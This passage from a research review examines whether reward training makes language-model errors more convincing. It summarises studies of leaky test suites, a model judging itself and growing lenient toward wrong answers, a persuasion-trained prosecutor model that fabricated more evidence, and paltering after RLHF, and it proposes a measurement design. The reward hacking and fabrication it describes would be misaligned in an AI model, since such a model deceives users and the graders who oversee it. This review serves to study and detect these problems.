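The shortcut does not always spread. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a flaw that already existed in a popular set of programming tasks. The original tests, about three per task, let some wrong programs through, and a later project wrote about 100 stricter tests for each task. Zhang trained two copies of the same model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the stricter ones, and repeated this five times. Zhang set the main comparisons and the criteria for success in advance, to avoid picking favourable results afterwards.

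On new tasks, the copy trained with stricter tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points, and a difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. About 14.5% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the stricter ones early in training, compared with 15.2% late in training, a difference that chance could easily explain. This share was also flat in a second family of models and fell in a third.

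Zhang examined all 2,821 of those programs in the main experiment and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests or disagreements about what the task required.

The original tests overstated progress, since the copy trained on them earned 8.4 points more reward without a matching advantage on new tasks. But the models already made the same mistakes before any training, and the weak tests already let them through, so training did not produce the wrong programs. Zhang found no sign of programs written to trick the tests.

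The result may differ from that of the digit experiment partly because a smaller share of accepted answers was wrong at the start. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the beginning when half were. Zhang's 15% is closest to the first case. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on the tasks with the weakest tests, 46% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, and the pattern across tasks hardly changed during training.

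The wrong programs also had little in common. In the largest group of repeated failures, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. In the digit task, by contrast, one trick worked for every prompt, and a model may find that easier to learn than many separate mistakes. Zhang's models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could produce a different result.

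### Rewards for convincing someone

A model rewarded for convincing a judge can learn a single habit that earns the reward across many problems. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the model itself as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. The judge saw each proposed answer but not the correct one. The format left the model little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

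Selection can't explain this result, because the number of errors hardly changed. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. Judges from other model families, which played no part in the training, also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, with one going from 48% to 57% and another from 76% to 92%. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge did not become more lenient.

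In a repeat with another model, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. The effect is also more limited when a model is already accurate, since a judge can't wrongly accept more answers than the model gets wrong.

Zhou largely fixed the problem by making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the model's. This cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to about 1%. The method requires a judge that can answer the question correctly. A judge that gets the Transformer paper's number wrong from memory would reject the correct reference, so it would need to look the number up.

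These results concern AI judges of arithmetic, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related change in general assistants. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace test, however, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with literally true statements). A grader that counts false statements would miss paltering.

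Training a model to persuade does not necessarily make its errors subtle, either. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. It received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. The reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

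The smaller of the two main models raised a stubborn juror's belief in guilt from 10% to 59% before training, and from 10% to 96% afterwards. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The researchers counted a claim as fabricated if nothing on the evidence list supported it, and counted distortions of real evidence separately. In this case, training also increased distortions, which are close to near misses.

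The later fabrications were also more obvious. The researchers showed invented claims from different stages of training to the same version of the model and asked it whether each was true. The later ones fooled it less often. Errors had become neither rarer nor subtler, because obvious ones could still convince the juror. The model also became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, so it may not have recognised some of its own inventions as false. The study used no human jurors, who might have been harder to convince with obvious inventions.

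Wei, Desai and colleagues then tried two remedies. Training taught the model to recognise fabrications almost perfectly but hardly changed its conduct in the trials. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of misconduct cut the number of types per trial by more than half, but also made the model less persuasive. The penalty reduced threats and other pressure more than it reduced false or distorted claims. One reason may be that six fabrications in a trial reduced the reward no more than one did, so a model that had already invented something could keep inventing without further penalty.

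### Stronger and newer models

Errors can become more plausible even if nobody rewards a model for being persuasive. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Errors from stronger models were much harder for the judges to detect. In mathematics, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

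The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one error, so differences between problems don't explain why the stronger models' errors were harder to detect. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A model that had only become better at reasoning would do this too, so the finding is not evidence that the stronger models had learned to please graders.

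Whether a user is better off with the stronger model depends on how many errors it makes. The judge missed 32% of the weaker model's errors and 83% of the stronger one's, so the stronger model would leave fewer undetected errors only if it made less than about 39% as many errors as the weaker one. These figures come from an automated judge of mathematics and from two different developers' models, so they are weak evidence of how one developer's models change over time.

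In OpenAI's figures, wrong claims were 65% less common in gpt-5-thinking than in its predecessor, o3, and serious errors fell by at least as large a proportion. Two small GPT-5 models had an unusual mix of citation errors, though the scoring may explain that. Neither comparison tested whether readers could spot the remaining errors. If readers missed 20% of o3's wrong claims, for example, gpt-5-thinking would leave more undetected errors per claim only if they missed more than 57% of its wrong claims.

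### Counting errors and testing readers together

A developer could settle the question for a particular model by keeping a copy from before training and asking both versions the same questions. For references, a program could look up every answer and sort the wrong ones into near misses and fabrications, with a person deciding the doubtful cases. Readers would judge a sample of each kind of error, mixed with correct references, without knowing which version had written them. For each version, the developer could then multiply the number of errors of each kind by the share readers missed.

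The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Near misses | Fabrications | Detection rate within each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Fall | Fall faster | Unchanged |
| Persuasion by switching to near misses | Rise | Fall | Unchanged |
| Persuasion by better presentation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
| Persuasion of an easily convinced judge | Rise | Rise | Unchanged or rises |

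Real training could combine several of these. The categories are also broad, so training could remove some kinds of error within a category more than others. If it removed most misspelt names but few swapped numbers, readers would detect a smaller share of near misses even though no individual error had become more convincing. The developer should therefore also compare detection rates on questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, and on the same type of near miss where possible.

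The test would require readers to judge about 170 errors of each kind from each version to measure a fall in detection from 70% to 60% with a margin of error of 10 points. If only 2% of the trained model's answers were fabrications, collecting 170 of them would take about 8,500 questions.

The developer could test whether the grader was responsible by training two copies from the same starting point, one graded by looking up every reference and the other graded by eye. If errors became harder for readers to detect only in the copy graded by eye, that model would have learned to exploit what its grader overlooks. If the same change appeared in both copies, selection or better reasoning would be the more likely cause.
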